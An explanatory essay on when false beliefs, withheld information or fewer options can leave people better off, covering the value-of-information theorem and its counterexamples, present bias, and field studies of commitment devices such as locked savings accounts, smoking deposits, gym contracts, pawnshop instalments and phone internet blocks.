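# Instrumental and Epistemic Rationality: When False Beliefs or Fewer Options Leave People Better Off

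## Rational belief, rational action, and why truth and options normally help

Epistemic rationality is believing things to the degree that one's evidence supports them. Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. The two usually go together. For example, someone who reads a train timetable correctly is more likely to catch the train.

Sometimes, though, people do better with a false belief, without some piece of information, or with fewer options. Some even do better with a disposition (a standing tendency to act in a certain way) that will lead them to act against their own interest when the occasion arises. These cases are puzzling partly because mathematics seems to rule some of them out. For an ideal decision-maker, meaning someone with consistent beliefs who always picks the best act given those beliefs, neither an extra option nor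 free information ever makes things worse in expectation. The exceptions arise where the assumptions behind these results fail.

A person can be rational in belief but not in action, or the reverse. Suppose Anna wants to stay dry on her walk to work. The forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, and it has rained after about nine in ten such forecasts. She is therefore about 90% sure of rain and takes an umbrella. Her belief and her action are both rational, even if the day stays dry and she doesn't need the umbrella. Her neighbour Ben saw the same forecast but is certain that it will stay dry, because he has planned a barbecue. His belief is irrational even if he turns out to be right, but leaving his umbrella at home is rational given that belief. Anna would have the opposite fault if she expected rain, wanted to stay dry and left her umbrella behind for no reason.

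Whether a belief is rational does not depend solely on whether it is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol that she believes is gin. She is instrumentally rational because her action fits her belief and her desire, but her false belief is about to lead her to drink petrol. The usual reason for wanting true beliefs is that plans based on false ones tend to fail. For a false belief to leave someone better off, its other benefits must outweigh this disadvantage.

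### Credence, expected utility and well-being

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Anna's credence in rain is 0.9, and it is calibrated because it matches how often such forecasts come true.

To get from credences to choices, decision theorists give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The expected utility of an act is the utility of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credence in that outcome, all added up. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, has a small example. Someone knows that the weather outside is sunny, windy or rainy, and has a credence of one third in each. She can stay in or go out, with these utilities:

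| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Going out has an expected utility of (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, so she stays in.

Utility in this sense is different from pleasure and not quite the same as well-being. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for them, and studies measure it mostly by reported satisfaction, mood and mental health. People mean at least three things by a life going well: feeling happy, getting what one wants, and succeeding by some standard that does not depend on one's own opinion. A person can have some of these without the others. A novelist who wrongly believes that thousands of people read her books may be very happy, although she wanted readers and has none. A doctor may save many lives, as she always hoped to, yet report a low mood for years.

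There is a similar dispute about which ends count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on a desire-based theory, people ought to do what best satisfies their strongest desires, so a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, his desire does not determine what he ought to do. The mathematics works with any utilities, so readers can follow it without choosing between these theories. But the choice matters a good deal for interpreting the evidence. If people with a flattering view of themselves report better moods, they have gained on one measure, but they may not have got more of what they want.

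### Why an extra option should not hurt

A person's option set is the list of acts open to them when they choose. An ideal agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, so the set is as valuable as its best act. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the economists' version, in which a person ranks option sets, called menus, by the highest utility each contains.

Suppose the person in the weather example can also go to the cinema. If the cinema has an expected utility of 5, she still stays in, and her position is still worth 8. If it has an expected utility of 9, she goes, and her position is worth 9. Her position is never worth less than 8, whatever the cinema's expected utility. *Harmful Options*, a 2008 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument without numbers: someone who now chooses X and is offered a worse Y can keep choosing X.

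The guarantee is about expectations, so the film may still turn out to be dreadful. The argument also assumes that an added option changes nothing else. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin denies that more choice is always at least as good as less. In the argument he opposes, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarizes it, people who do not want the additional option can decline it and lose nothing, and those who want it gain. That follows only if the option does not tempt people, take time to consider, or alter how others treat them.

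### The value of information

The second result concerns gathering evidence before acting. It grew out of a puzzle about probability that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces through several philosophers. One of them, A. J. Ayer, imagined in 1957 a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact together with everything else the bettor knows. If both probabilities may be correct relative to their own evidence, why should the bettor rely on the one based on more evidence?

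Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, had published an answer in 1931. She used the example of a playing card drawn from an ordinary pack and lying face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, but the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Hosiasson argued that the probability that takes the mark into account is the better guide, because people use probabilities to choose, and a person who chooses with more information can expect to gain at least as much. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in a note he never published. David Blackwell extended the idea in 1951, and I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Later writers mostly overlooked the paper by Hosiasson, whom the Gestapo murdered in Vilnius in 1942, but Torsell's history restores some of the credit to her.

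The value of information theorem, in its standard form, concerns a person who can learn the answer to a question before making a choice, without giving anything up. Exactly one of the possible answers is true, and she will update on it by conditioning, which means that her new credence in any claim will be her earlier credence in it on the supposition that this answer was true. Under these conditions, learning before she chooses has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. It has more if she gives some credence to an answer that would make the option she would choose now no longer one of the best.

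This is not obvious, because true information can lead to a worse choice, as Pettigrew shows with the weather example. Suppose the day is windy, and the person learns only that it will not rain, which is true. Her credence is now split evenly between sun and wind, so the expected value of going out rises to (14 + 6)/2 = 10. She goes out and gets 6, but without the information she would have stayed in and got 8.

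The theorem survives because she has to decide whether to look before she knows which kind of day it is. Here is what happens to her on each:

| Weather | Chooses without looking | Learns whether it will rain, then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Stays in: 8 | Goes out: 14 |
| Windy | Stays in: 8 | Goes out: 6 |
| Rainy | Stays in: 8 | Stays in: 8 |
| Average | 8 | 28/3, or about 9.3 |

Looking leaves her 6 better off on a sunny day, 2 worse off on a windy one, and no different in the rain. She is as likely to lose by looking as to gain, but the gain is larger because she changes her plan only when what she learns makes the new act better on average, counting the cases where it misleads her. A more detailed forecast would be better still. If she could learn exactly which of the three kinds of weather it was, she would go out only in the sun, for an average of (14 + 8 + 8)/3 = 10. Hosiasson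 also proved the general result that if one free observation includes everything in another free one, it is never worth less.

The proof comes down to one inequality. Write *a* for an act, *E* for a possible answer, Cr(*E*) for the person's credence in it and EU(*a* | *E*) for the expected utility of the act once she has learnt it. Then

max over *a* of Σ Cr(*E*) · EU(*a* | *E*)  ≤  Σ Cr(*E*) · max over *a* of EU(*a* | *E*),

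where both sums run over the possible answers. On the left she must pick one act and live with its average across all the answers. On the right she picks the best act for each answer and then takes the average. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts the principle in a line: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* offers a comparison with taxes. A government that wants to maximize total net income can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each state the regime that produces the most net income there. Choosing state by state cannot produce a lower total than the single regime, because it does at least as well in every state.

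The theorem can also be understood through the result about options. Someone who will learn whether it rains is choosing among four plans. She can stay in regardless (worth 8), go out regardless (7), go out if it is dry and stay in if it is wet (28/3), or stay in if it is dry and go out if it is wet (17/3). Without the information, she has only the first two plans. Free information adds plans and removes none, so it is valuable for the same reason that an extra option is harmless.

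### What both results assume

The cases in which ignorance, error or a shorter list of options pays all break at least one of the following assumptions.

First, preferences must be stable. A person must want the same things when she chooses from a menu as when she judges it beforehand. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer describe a diner who would prefer one dish to another if she had no choice at lunch, but who will find the second more tempting at the table. She can't simply ignore the tempting dish, and may strictly prefer a menu without it, either because she expects to give in or because resisting is itself unpleasant. The information theorem has the same weakness, since a person must still have the same aims when she hears the answer as when she decided to ask. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that the standard arguments for maximising expected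 utility also assume settled values, whereas real people are often unsure what they value.

Deliberation must be free as well. Ahmed and Salow use "free" to mean without any cost in money, time or lost opportunities, so nobody has to read everything on a subject before writing about it. Small costs change the theory little. In the weather example, the forecast is worth 28/3 − 8 = 4/3 units of utility, and the person should check it if checking costs her less than that. But comparing a long list of options takes effort, which can outweigh the gain from finding a slightly better one.

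A less obvious assumption in Good's proof is that beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to. Schwarz's counterexample is a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. Before choosing, she can read a plot summary that reveals the villain. If she does, the novel is spoilt and she will take the biography. The summary is true and free, and it would change her choice, but she is right not to read it. Good's proof gives the novel a fixed value in each state of the world, whether or not she knows the plot, but in this case knowing the plot lowers that value. The assumption also fails for any belief that cheers, frightens or calms the person who holds it.

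A standard reply to cases like this, which Wheeler describes as a piece of Bayesian lore, is that the apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. (Bayesians model rational belief as credences updated by conditioning.) This reply saves the theorem but makes it harder to apply. If spoilt suspense and dread both count as costs, we have to know how a piece of news will feel before we can tell whether the theorem applies to it, and we can't work that out from the mathematics.

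The argument that truth and options help also requires that nobody else reacts to one's beliefs or options. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires it. Having more options can also leave someone worse off in this way. If the seller knows a buyer's spending limit, a buyer whose employer allows her to spend £10,000 may pay more than one with a limit of £8,000.

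Schwarz has a stranger case of this, in which the reaction comes in advance. A player must take either a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she foresaw that the player would look, she put $1 in the black box; if she foresaw that the player would not, she put $2 in the white one. The other box is empty, and the player thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, the player takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. After looking, the player becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it, and so takes the black box, which by the player's earlier credences is worth only 50 cents. The glance was free and the rain had nothing to do with the money, yet looking was a mistake. (Schwarz's reckoning assumes causal decision theory, on which acts count only for what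 they would bring about.)

Finally, both results assume a rule of choice. The result about options requires only that a person score each act on its own and choose the one with the highest score. The information theorem requires expected utility or something close to it, and Pettigrew notes that the theorem can fail for people who are especially averse to risk or to unknown odds.

The information theorem also requires that the possible answers be true and not overlap. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief in someone's pocket is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. A bet on it gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Without information the bet is worth −1/3, so one should refuse it. The owner then offers a hint, saying "rose or teal" if the handkerchief is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Whichever hint comes, a listener who takes it at face value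 thinks teal now has a probability of 1/2, values the bet at 1/2 and accepts. This listener therefore always accepts a bet that loses on average, because they treat the content of the hint as all they have learnt. A listener who knew how the owner picks the hints would see that "teal or ochre" comes only when the handkerchief is ochre, refuse the bet in that case, and profit on average from asking.

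### Three things people call irrational

Discussions of these cases often go wrong because people apply the word "irrational" to a belief, to giving up an option, and to an act that results from a useful disposition.

A belief is epistemically irrational when it goes against the evidence. Suppose doctors give a patient a 30% chance of recovery, and she has no better information than they do. If she is certain that she will recover, her belief is epistemically irrational. The belief may help her sleep, but that benefit isn't evidence that she will recover. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether following the evidence is itself only a means to one's ends.

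Giving up an option need not involve any error, even when it looks foolish. Before a party, a man hands his car keys to a friend because he expects that after four drinks he will want to drive. His prediction is accurate, and handing over the keys is a good way to get home alive. Arrangements like this, in which people remove or penalise some of their own future options, are called commitment devices. They look irrational only to someone who assumes that people will want the same things later as they want now.

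Useful dispositions are harder to judge. Suppose a shopkeeper chases every thief, however much business he loses by it. Everyone in the neighbourhood knows this, and he loses very little stock. One busy Saturday, a stranger who is leaving town for good steals a bar of chocolate. The shopkeeper locks the door and chases him, losing far more in sales than the chocolate was worth, and no other thief will ever hear about it. The chase does him no good, but over the years he is better off for being disposed to chase thieves. If instrumental rationality consists in choosing the best available means, he may have been rational to acquire the disposition and irrational to act on it that Saturday. These are two choices, made at different times from different option sets. Anyone who calls the chase rational has to explain why the second choice is rational if the first was.

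## A savings account that cannot be opened early

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He correctly predicts that the song will make him want to steer towards it, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story as his model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

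The economist Robert Strotz had described a more everyday version in 1955. People make the plan that seems best to them and later abandon it, although nothing has happened that they didn't foresee. Someone in this position may never notice the pattern and go on making plans that she will break. If she does notice, she can settle for the best plan she will actually keep, or she can bind herself to the one she prefers. A savings account that stays locked until an agreed date is a way of binding oneself, and so is a limit on phone use. (People also bind themselves to influence others, and some try to do it by resolve alone, but a savings lock works only on the saver.)

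### Why the plan reverses

Suppose that saving will lower a woman's utility by 6 units tomorrow, because she has to go without something, and raise it by 10 the day after. She has present bias, which means she gives extra weight to immediate losses and gains. In the simple model that the economist David Laibson popularized in 1997, she counts today's payoffs in full and multiplies every later payoff by the same number, β (beta), which is one half in this example.

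Today, the cost and the reward are both in the future, so she halves them. The plan is worth −3 + 5 = +2, and she intends to save. Tomorrow the cost is immediate but the reward is still a day away, so the plan is worth −6 + 5 = −1, and she drops it.

Ordinary impatience does not have this effect. If payoffs lost half their value with each day of delay, the plan would be worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 today and −6 + 5 = −1 tomorrow. Unlike a present-biased person, who intends to save and then changes her mind, she would never have intended to save, so she would have no use for a lock.

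If she can still drop the plan tomorrow, she will, and her position today is worth 0. If she can't, it is worth +2. The option to drop the plan therefore makes her worse off by the values she holds today, because her preferences change over time.

The lock helps only some people. A person whose β is at least 0.6 will save tomorrow without one, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. She gains nothing from a lock and loses the freedom to change her plan if her roof needs urgent repair.

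### The SEED account

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a lock of this kind in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, working with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Their SEED account ("Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits") paid 4% a year, the same as an ordinary account, and differed only in that clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a goal they had set themselves. Of the 202 people who opened one, 140 chose a date, such as the month when school fees fell due, and 62 chose an amount. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area. Clients did not have to make further deposits. For a small fee, they could also get a locked coin box. The bank kept the only key, but the box was easy to break. Of the 202 clients, 167 took one.

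The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of the bank, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited the first group, talked about the importance of saving and offered the SEED account. The second group had the same visit without the offer, to test whether encouragement alone would make people save. The third group had no visit. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted.

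To identify present bias, Ashraf and colleagues asked people in a survey whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and about fifteen minutes later asked them to choose between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, as the model predicts for present-biased people. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account than other women. For men the difference was only 4.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that women in the region usually manage the household's money and so have more reason to notice the problem and look for a remedy. But 19.8% of people were more patient about the near choice than the distant one, so some of the answers were probably noise.

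After six months, people offered the account had increased their total balances at the bank by 235 pesos more than the group that had no visit, a difference equal to 47% of what they had held at the start. After twelve months the difference was 411 pesos, or 82%. That was about $8, enough to pay for two visits to a doctor. These averages include everyone who turned the offer down.

The evidence for these averages is not strong, because both are statistically significant only at the 10% level and neither differs reliably from the average for people who had the visit without the offer. But a few large savers can distort an average, and the result is clearer for the share of people who raised their savings by more than a fifth. People offered the account were 6.4 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had only the visit, and 10.1 points more likely than people who had neither.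 The extra money does not seem to have come from clients' other accounts at the same bank.

The lock did not make people deposit money. Half of the accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within a year. Just two clients arranged automatic transfers. The lock can stop the woman in the worked example from spending what she has saved, but she fails earlier, when she has to give up 6 tomorrow. Ashraf and colleagues also call the effect of higher savings on welfare ambiguous, because people may have needed the money they had locked away.

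### A deposit that smokers lose

A penalty can give people a reason to stick to a plan at the moment when doing so is hard. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a contract under which they deposited money and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. John (2018) reports in *When Commitment Fails* that 11% of the smokers signed and that the offer raised the rate of quitting by 3 percentage points. Of those who signed, 66% failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos.

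For every hundred smokers offered the contract, eleven signed, about seven of those lost a total of roughly 2,000 pesos, and three more people quit than would have otherwise. Each extra person who quit therefore corresponds to around 670 pesos in forfeited savings. If the three stay off cigarettes, most people would think the contract well worth offering. But the smokers who lost their deposits still smoke, so they did not share in the benefit.

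### Penalties that are too small

The failures are to be expected if people know that they have present bias but underestimate it, which economists call partial naivety. Suppose the woman in the example can sign a contract today that fines her if she doesn't save tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, saving will feel like a loss of 1, so any fine of at least 1 will make her save, assuming she saves when the fine equals the loss. If she knows that she will halve delayed payoffs, she sets the fine at 1, saves, and never pays it.

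Now suppose she thinks delayed payoffs will shrink only to 0.55 of their value. She expects saving to feel like −6 + 5.5 = −0.5, so she chooses a fine of 0.5. When tomorrow comes, saving feels like −1, so she pays the fine instead of saving. If she had believed she had no present bias, she would have seen no need for a contract. She still would not have saved, but she would have kept the 0.5.

| What she thinks β will be (it is really 0.5) | Fine she chooses | What she does | Result, without discounting |
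|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Saves | +4 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | Pays the fine | −0.5 |
| 1 | None | Neither saves nor pays | 0 |

A slightly false belief about herself therefore leaves her worse off than a very false one. An enormous fine would make her save if she could, but it is dangerous if something might prevent her from saving. With a 10% chance of an emergency, a fine of 100 would cost her 10 on average, far more than the 4 she gains by saving. In John's model people therefore choose the smallest fine that they think will work, and it fails if they even slightly underestimate the fine they need. The model also predicts that some people who know how severe their present bias is will refuse to sign, because the fine they need is too risky.

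John tested these predictions with 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao, working with a different bank. All of them were offered help with a savings plan and a free ordinary account. Half were also offered an account that committed them to regular deposits, usually weekly. Clients who fell three deposits behind had to pay a penalty to charity. They chose the amount themselves, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their savings goal, and 80% chose the minimum. The 150-peso minimum was about a day's wage.

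Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 accepted. The offer raised bank balances by an average of 429 pesos by people's goal dates, while those offered no lock saved an average of 27 pesos. A quarter of the sample was offered a copy of the SEED account, which raised balances by an average of 148 pesos. But 63 of the 114 who accepted (55%) defaulted and paid the penalty. The average was high because the other 51 completed their plans and saved between 950 and 7,150 pesos each.

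Bad luck alone does not explain the 63 defaults. Someone could sign a good contract, fall ill and default without having been wrong to sign. But such misfortunes should occur throughout the savings period, and 35 of the 114 clients stopped right after their opening deposit. Only ten defaulted after making more than five deposits. In John's follow-up survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8% a week, far too low to explain why almost a third of clients gave up at the start.

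John also tried to measure how well people knew their own weaknesses. She asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers, valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to open the account and then default. Those who reported a lot of temptation tended not to open it. This fits partial naivety, although the measure is crude and some of the comparisons involve only about a hundred people. Clients who overestimated their income would also have defaulted, but many would have made a few deposits first.

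John suggests that adults may misjudge their own present bias, despite years of observing it, because what they learn may not carry over to a new situation. A woman who knows that she can't save on her own may have no idea how she will behave under a contract. The strength of the bias also varies. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide between thirty and fifty minutes of tedious tasks over two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain than when it was only likely. Someone who has observed herself mainly in uncertain situations could therefore underestimate how biased she will be when an immediate reward is certain.

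### How firm is the demand?

An experiment at a gym in the American Midwest has made it harder to treat signing such a contract as evidence that people know about their present bias and want help with it, as researchers used to do. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option could never pay more, so the only apparent reason to choose it was to push oneself to go. It was chosen by 49% of members. The share was 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

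The researchers also offered people $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less. A self-control problem could explain wanting to commit to more exercise, or conceivably less, but not both. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or tended to accept whatever they were offered. Their checks suggest that participants had not simply confused the two offers.

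The contracts did change behaviour. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times on average than they otherwise would have. But when the researchers told people how often they had gone in the past, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer chose contracts to go more often. If contracts appealed mainly to people who understood their own weakness, this information should have increased demand for them.

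Carrera and colleagues use attendance and forecasts to estimate that members' β was 0.55 on average, and that members believed it was 0.84. With those values, the woman in the savings example would turn down a lock because she would expect to save without one (8.4 is more than 6), and she would then fail to save (5.5 is less than 6). They also estimate that people who took the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits lost the equivalent of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 each, respectively, mainly because those who missed the target forfeited $80. These figures depend on a model in which each visit has a long-run benefit of $9.66. Paying everyone a small amount per visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

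Results elsewhere vary widely. In the more than fifty studies that Suchy and Toussaert (2024) collected for *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, between 11% and 93% of people accepted some form of commitment. Part of the variation must come from the contracts, since some are much more useful than others. But the rates also seem to depend on how demand is measured, and are generally highest when people rank the options and lowest when they put a price on them. To test this, Suchy and Toussaert ran an experiment in which people stated their preferences over restricted food menus, using each of three methods twice. When they last updated its registration, in August 2025, they had posted no results.

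The people who most need to restrict their future choices may be the least interested in doing so. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014) let people in two home grocery programmes commit to the food they had ordered in advance. About half did so, but those more inclined to change their orders on delivery were less likely to commit.

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) measured what such people miss out on, in an experiment with about 4,500 pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City. The borrowers had left valuables, typically gold, as security for three-month loans. The usual contract lets them repay whenever they like, but if they don't repay in full, they lose the gold and everything they have paid so far. This happened with 44% of loans, although borrowers on average put their chance of recovering the gold at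 92%. Some borrowers instead had to pay in three monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on any that were late. This cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and the average cost of borrowing by 19%. Yet when another group could choose between the two contracts, only 11% chose the instalments.

Because some borrowers had no choice, the researchers could work out what instalments did for people who would have refused them. Those people kept the flexible contract if they had a choice and paid in instalments if they didn't, so any difference between the two groups must come from them. Instalments cut their costs by 192 pesos on average, at least as much as for borrowers in general. Present bias, as the survey measured it, did not predict who chose instalments. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence, though they can't prove it. People who are sure that they will repay see no point in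 a contract that makes repayment more likely. Like the woman in the last row of the table, these borrowers would have refused the contract, but someone else imposed it on them and it made them better off.

People who slightly underestimate their bias may choose a commitment that is too weak, and people who don't see the bias at all may refuse one that would help. Both would benefit from a more accurate belief about themselves. Removing an option can be instrumentally rational, but choosing the right option to remove depends on epistemic rationality about one's own future behaviour.

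### When resisting has a cost

In the examples so far, a lock has helped only people who would otherwise give in to temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer, who described the diner and the tempting dish, published a model in 2001 that also covers people who resist.

They give each option two numbers, *u* for how good it is in the person's considered judgement and *v* for how tempting it is. If she chooses *x* from a menu, she gets *u*(*x*) minus the cost of self-control, which is how far *v*(*x*) falls below the *v* of the most tempting option on the menu. The value of the menu is the highest result she can get from any option on it.

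To compare this with present bias, suppose saving has a *u* of 2, spending has a *u* of 0, and only spending is tempting. If spending has a *v* of 1, she would get 2 − 1 = 1 from saving and 0 from spending, so she saves. With a lock she would also save but would get 2, so the lock is worth 1 to her even though it doesn't change what she does. If spending has a *v* of 3, saving without the lock would give her 2 − 3 = −1, so she spends and gets 0, and the lock is worth 2.

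The two models differ on whether people who keep to their plans have reason to want a lock. A woman whose problem is present bias, and who knows that her β is 0.7, does not, but a woman who struggles to resist spending her savings does. Some evidence suggests that people like the second woman exist. John cites a laboratory experiment in which Séverine Toussaert classified between 23% and 36% of participants as people who resist temptation but find it hard. At a college canteen, Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, analysed 3,666 choices and found no sign that people changed their minds about how healthy a meal they wanted. Even so, those who exerted self-control took up a commitment device.

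Ashraf and colleagues point out that their results support present bias, the temptation model or both, but don't show which. Under the temptation model, balances are an incomplete measure of what a locked account is worth, because a client who would have saved the same amount in an ordinary account may still have been spared a year of resisting the urge to withdraw money.

### Whose preferences count?

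Today, the woman in the first example wants to save, but tomorrow she will want not to. Locking the account enforces her earlier preference over her later one, so whether it makes her better off depends on which preference counts.

Most economists who work on the subject side with the earlier self. John judges a contract by adding up its payoffs as seen in advance, without discounting any period, and Carrera and colleagues use a similar long-run standard. By this standard saving is worth 10 − 6 = +4. One argument for it is that the woman favours saving today and will be glad of it the day after tomorrow, when she has the 10. She prefers not to save only at the moment when she has to pay, so that preference looks more like a lapse than a considered view.

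The reply is that tomorrow is the only day on which she has to give anything up to save. Prudence is easy today because she won't go without until then. Present bias is also part of how people value things, and an economist who treats it as a mistake is deciding for them how much the present should matter. On this view, the woman is not better off when the lock makes her save, because it only lets her preferences at one time override her preferences at another.

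The earlier self is also not always the more prudent one. In *When choice matters*, Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026) asked participants in a long-running study in Peru to pick a snack to eat after a blood test, and 68.5% wanted to commit to their choice. The researchers overrode some of these commitments and made people choose on the spot. This made people who had committed to a healthy snack less likely to eat one, but made those who had committed to an unhealthy snack more likely to eat a healthy one. Some movement in both directions is inevitable, because a person who has picked the healthy snack can only switch to something worse. Still, a lock holds people to whatever they chose in advance, healthy or not.

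The later self may also have learnt something. A client who wants her money back because her child is in hospital has not given in to temptation, and her earlier self would agree with her if she had known. The SEED account made exceptions for emergencies that clients could document. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has a single ranking of menus, so it avoids conflict between selves. But the person makes that ranking beforehand, and her later craving counts only as a drawback, so her earlier judgement takes priority in this model too.

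Some of the results hold whether people are judged by their earlier or their later preferences. In John's study, clients who defaulted after the opening deposit were worse off by both standards. At first they wanted savings, but they got almost none, and later they would have preferred not to pay a penalty. In the pawnshops, impatience could explain borrowers' preference for the flexible contract only if they discounted the future at more than 1,000% a year, which DiTraglia and colleagues consider implausible.

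Clients' choices after the lock ended also give some evidence of what they thought of it. Two-thirds of the clients who completed John's savings plan signed up for another, though this took a good deal of paperwork. In the SEED experiment, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had matured by the end of the year, and clients kept their savings in 109 of them and renewed the lock. That was an easy decision for many of them, since half of all the accounts held only the opening 100 pesos.

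## A phone with its internet access blocked

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, measured well-being directly, whereas a larger savings balance is only indirect evidence that a lock improved someone's life. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks with an app called Freedom. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a laptop or tablet.

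The researchers randomly assigned 242 people to start the block at once (the early group) and 225 to use their phones as usual for two weeks before starting it (the late group). In this crossover design, the late group serves as a comparison for the early one and then repeats the experiment. Everyone answered the same survey and took the same attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four.

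The survey combined life satisfaction and mood into a well-being score, and symptoms such as depression, anxiety and anger into a mental health score. Both scores go up to seven, and higher is better. In the attention test, people had to press a key when they saw a city but not when they saw a mountain. The figures in bold come from the end of each group's block.

| | Start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
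|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being, early group | 4.65 | **5.05** | 4.89 |
| Well-being, late group | 4.45 | 4.54 | **4.93** |
| Mental health, early group | 4.58 | **5.22** | 5.08 |
| Mental health, late group | 4.45 | 4.49 | **5.11** |
| Attention, early group | 2.75 | **2.91** | 2.85 |
| Attention, late group | 2.85 | 2.81 | **3.00** |
| Minutes on phone per day, early group | 314 | **161** | 265 |
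| Minutes on phone per day, late group | 336 | 322 | **190** |

Scores for well-being, mental health and attention all rose in each group while its phones were blocked from the internet, and none changed reliably in the late group while it waited. Castelo and colleagues divide the average change by how much the changes varied from person to person, getting 0.45 for well-being, 0.56 for mental health and 0.23 for attention. They compare the gain in attention to the effect of being ten years younger.

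Most trials of social media divide their effects by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another, so their numbers are not comparable with these. The early group's well-being rose 0.31 points more than the late group's in the first two weeks. The paper's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the gain was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still large for a trial of this kind.

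The paper's finding that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three measures is weak evidence that blocking the internet helped. While the late group was still waiting, 47% improved in well-being, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention. If those changes were independent of one another, about 86% of the group would have improved on at least one measure without blocking anything. The difference in well-being between the groups is more informative, since 75% of the early group improved over the same two weeks.

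### Why it might work, and what happened afterwards

During the block, people reported spending more time socializing in person, exercising and being outdoors, and less time watching or reading media on any device. They slept about 17 minutes more a night and felt more connected to others. They also felt more in control of themselves, which accounted for about 40% of the gain in well-being in the researchers' analysis, more than any other factor. This is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which resisting temptation is itself a burden. But people rated their self-control and well-being in the same survey, and someone who feels better for another reason may also feel more in control. None of these factors explained the improvement in attention.

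When the early group got its access back, phone use rose but stayed 49 minutes a day below its starting level. Well-being fell from 5.05 to 4.89, so people still had more than half of the gain two weeks after the block ended. Castelo and colleagues suggest that the benefits lasted because people continued to use their phones less.

### Who kept to the block

Of the 467 people who had agreed to the block, 266 (57%) set it up, and 119 (about a quarter) kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days. Their payment did not depend on whether they used the block.

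The main results include people who never set up the block or soon turned it off, so they probably understate the benefit to someone who keeps it on. The effects were somewhat larger, at 0.50, 0.68 and 0.26, for those who kept it on for at least ten days. But this comparison drops everyone else, so random assignment no longer protects it from bias. For example, people who were having a good fortnight may have found the block easier to keep on.

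Dropouts could bias the results in the other direction. The main results cover only the 313 people who completed all three surveys, 249 of whom had set up the block. Of the 201 people who agreed to the block but never set it up, only 64 are in the results. If the missing people avoided the block because they correctly expected to be miserable without their phones, the averages are too favourable. The people who dropped out also had worse mental health and attention at the start.

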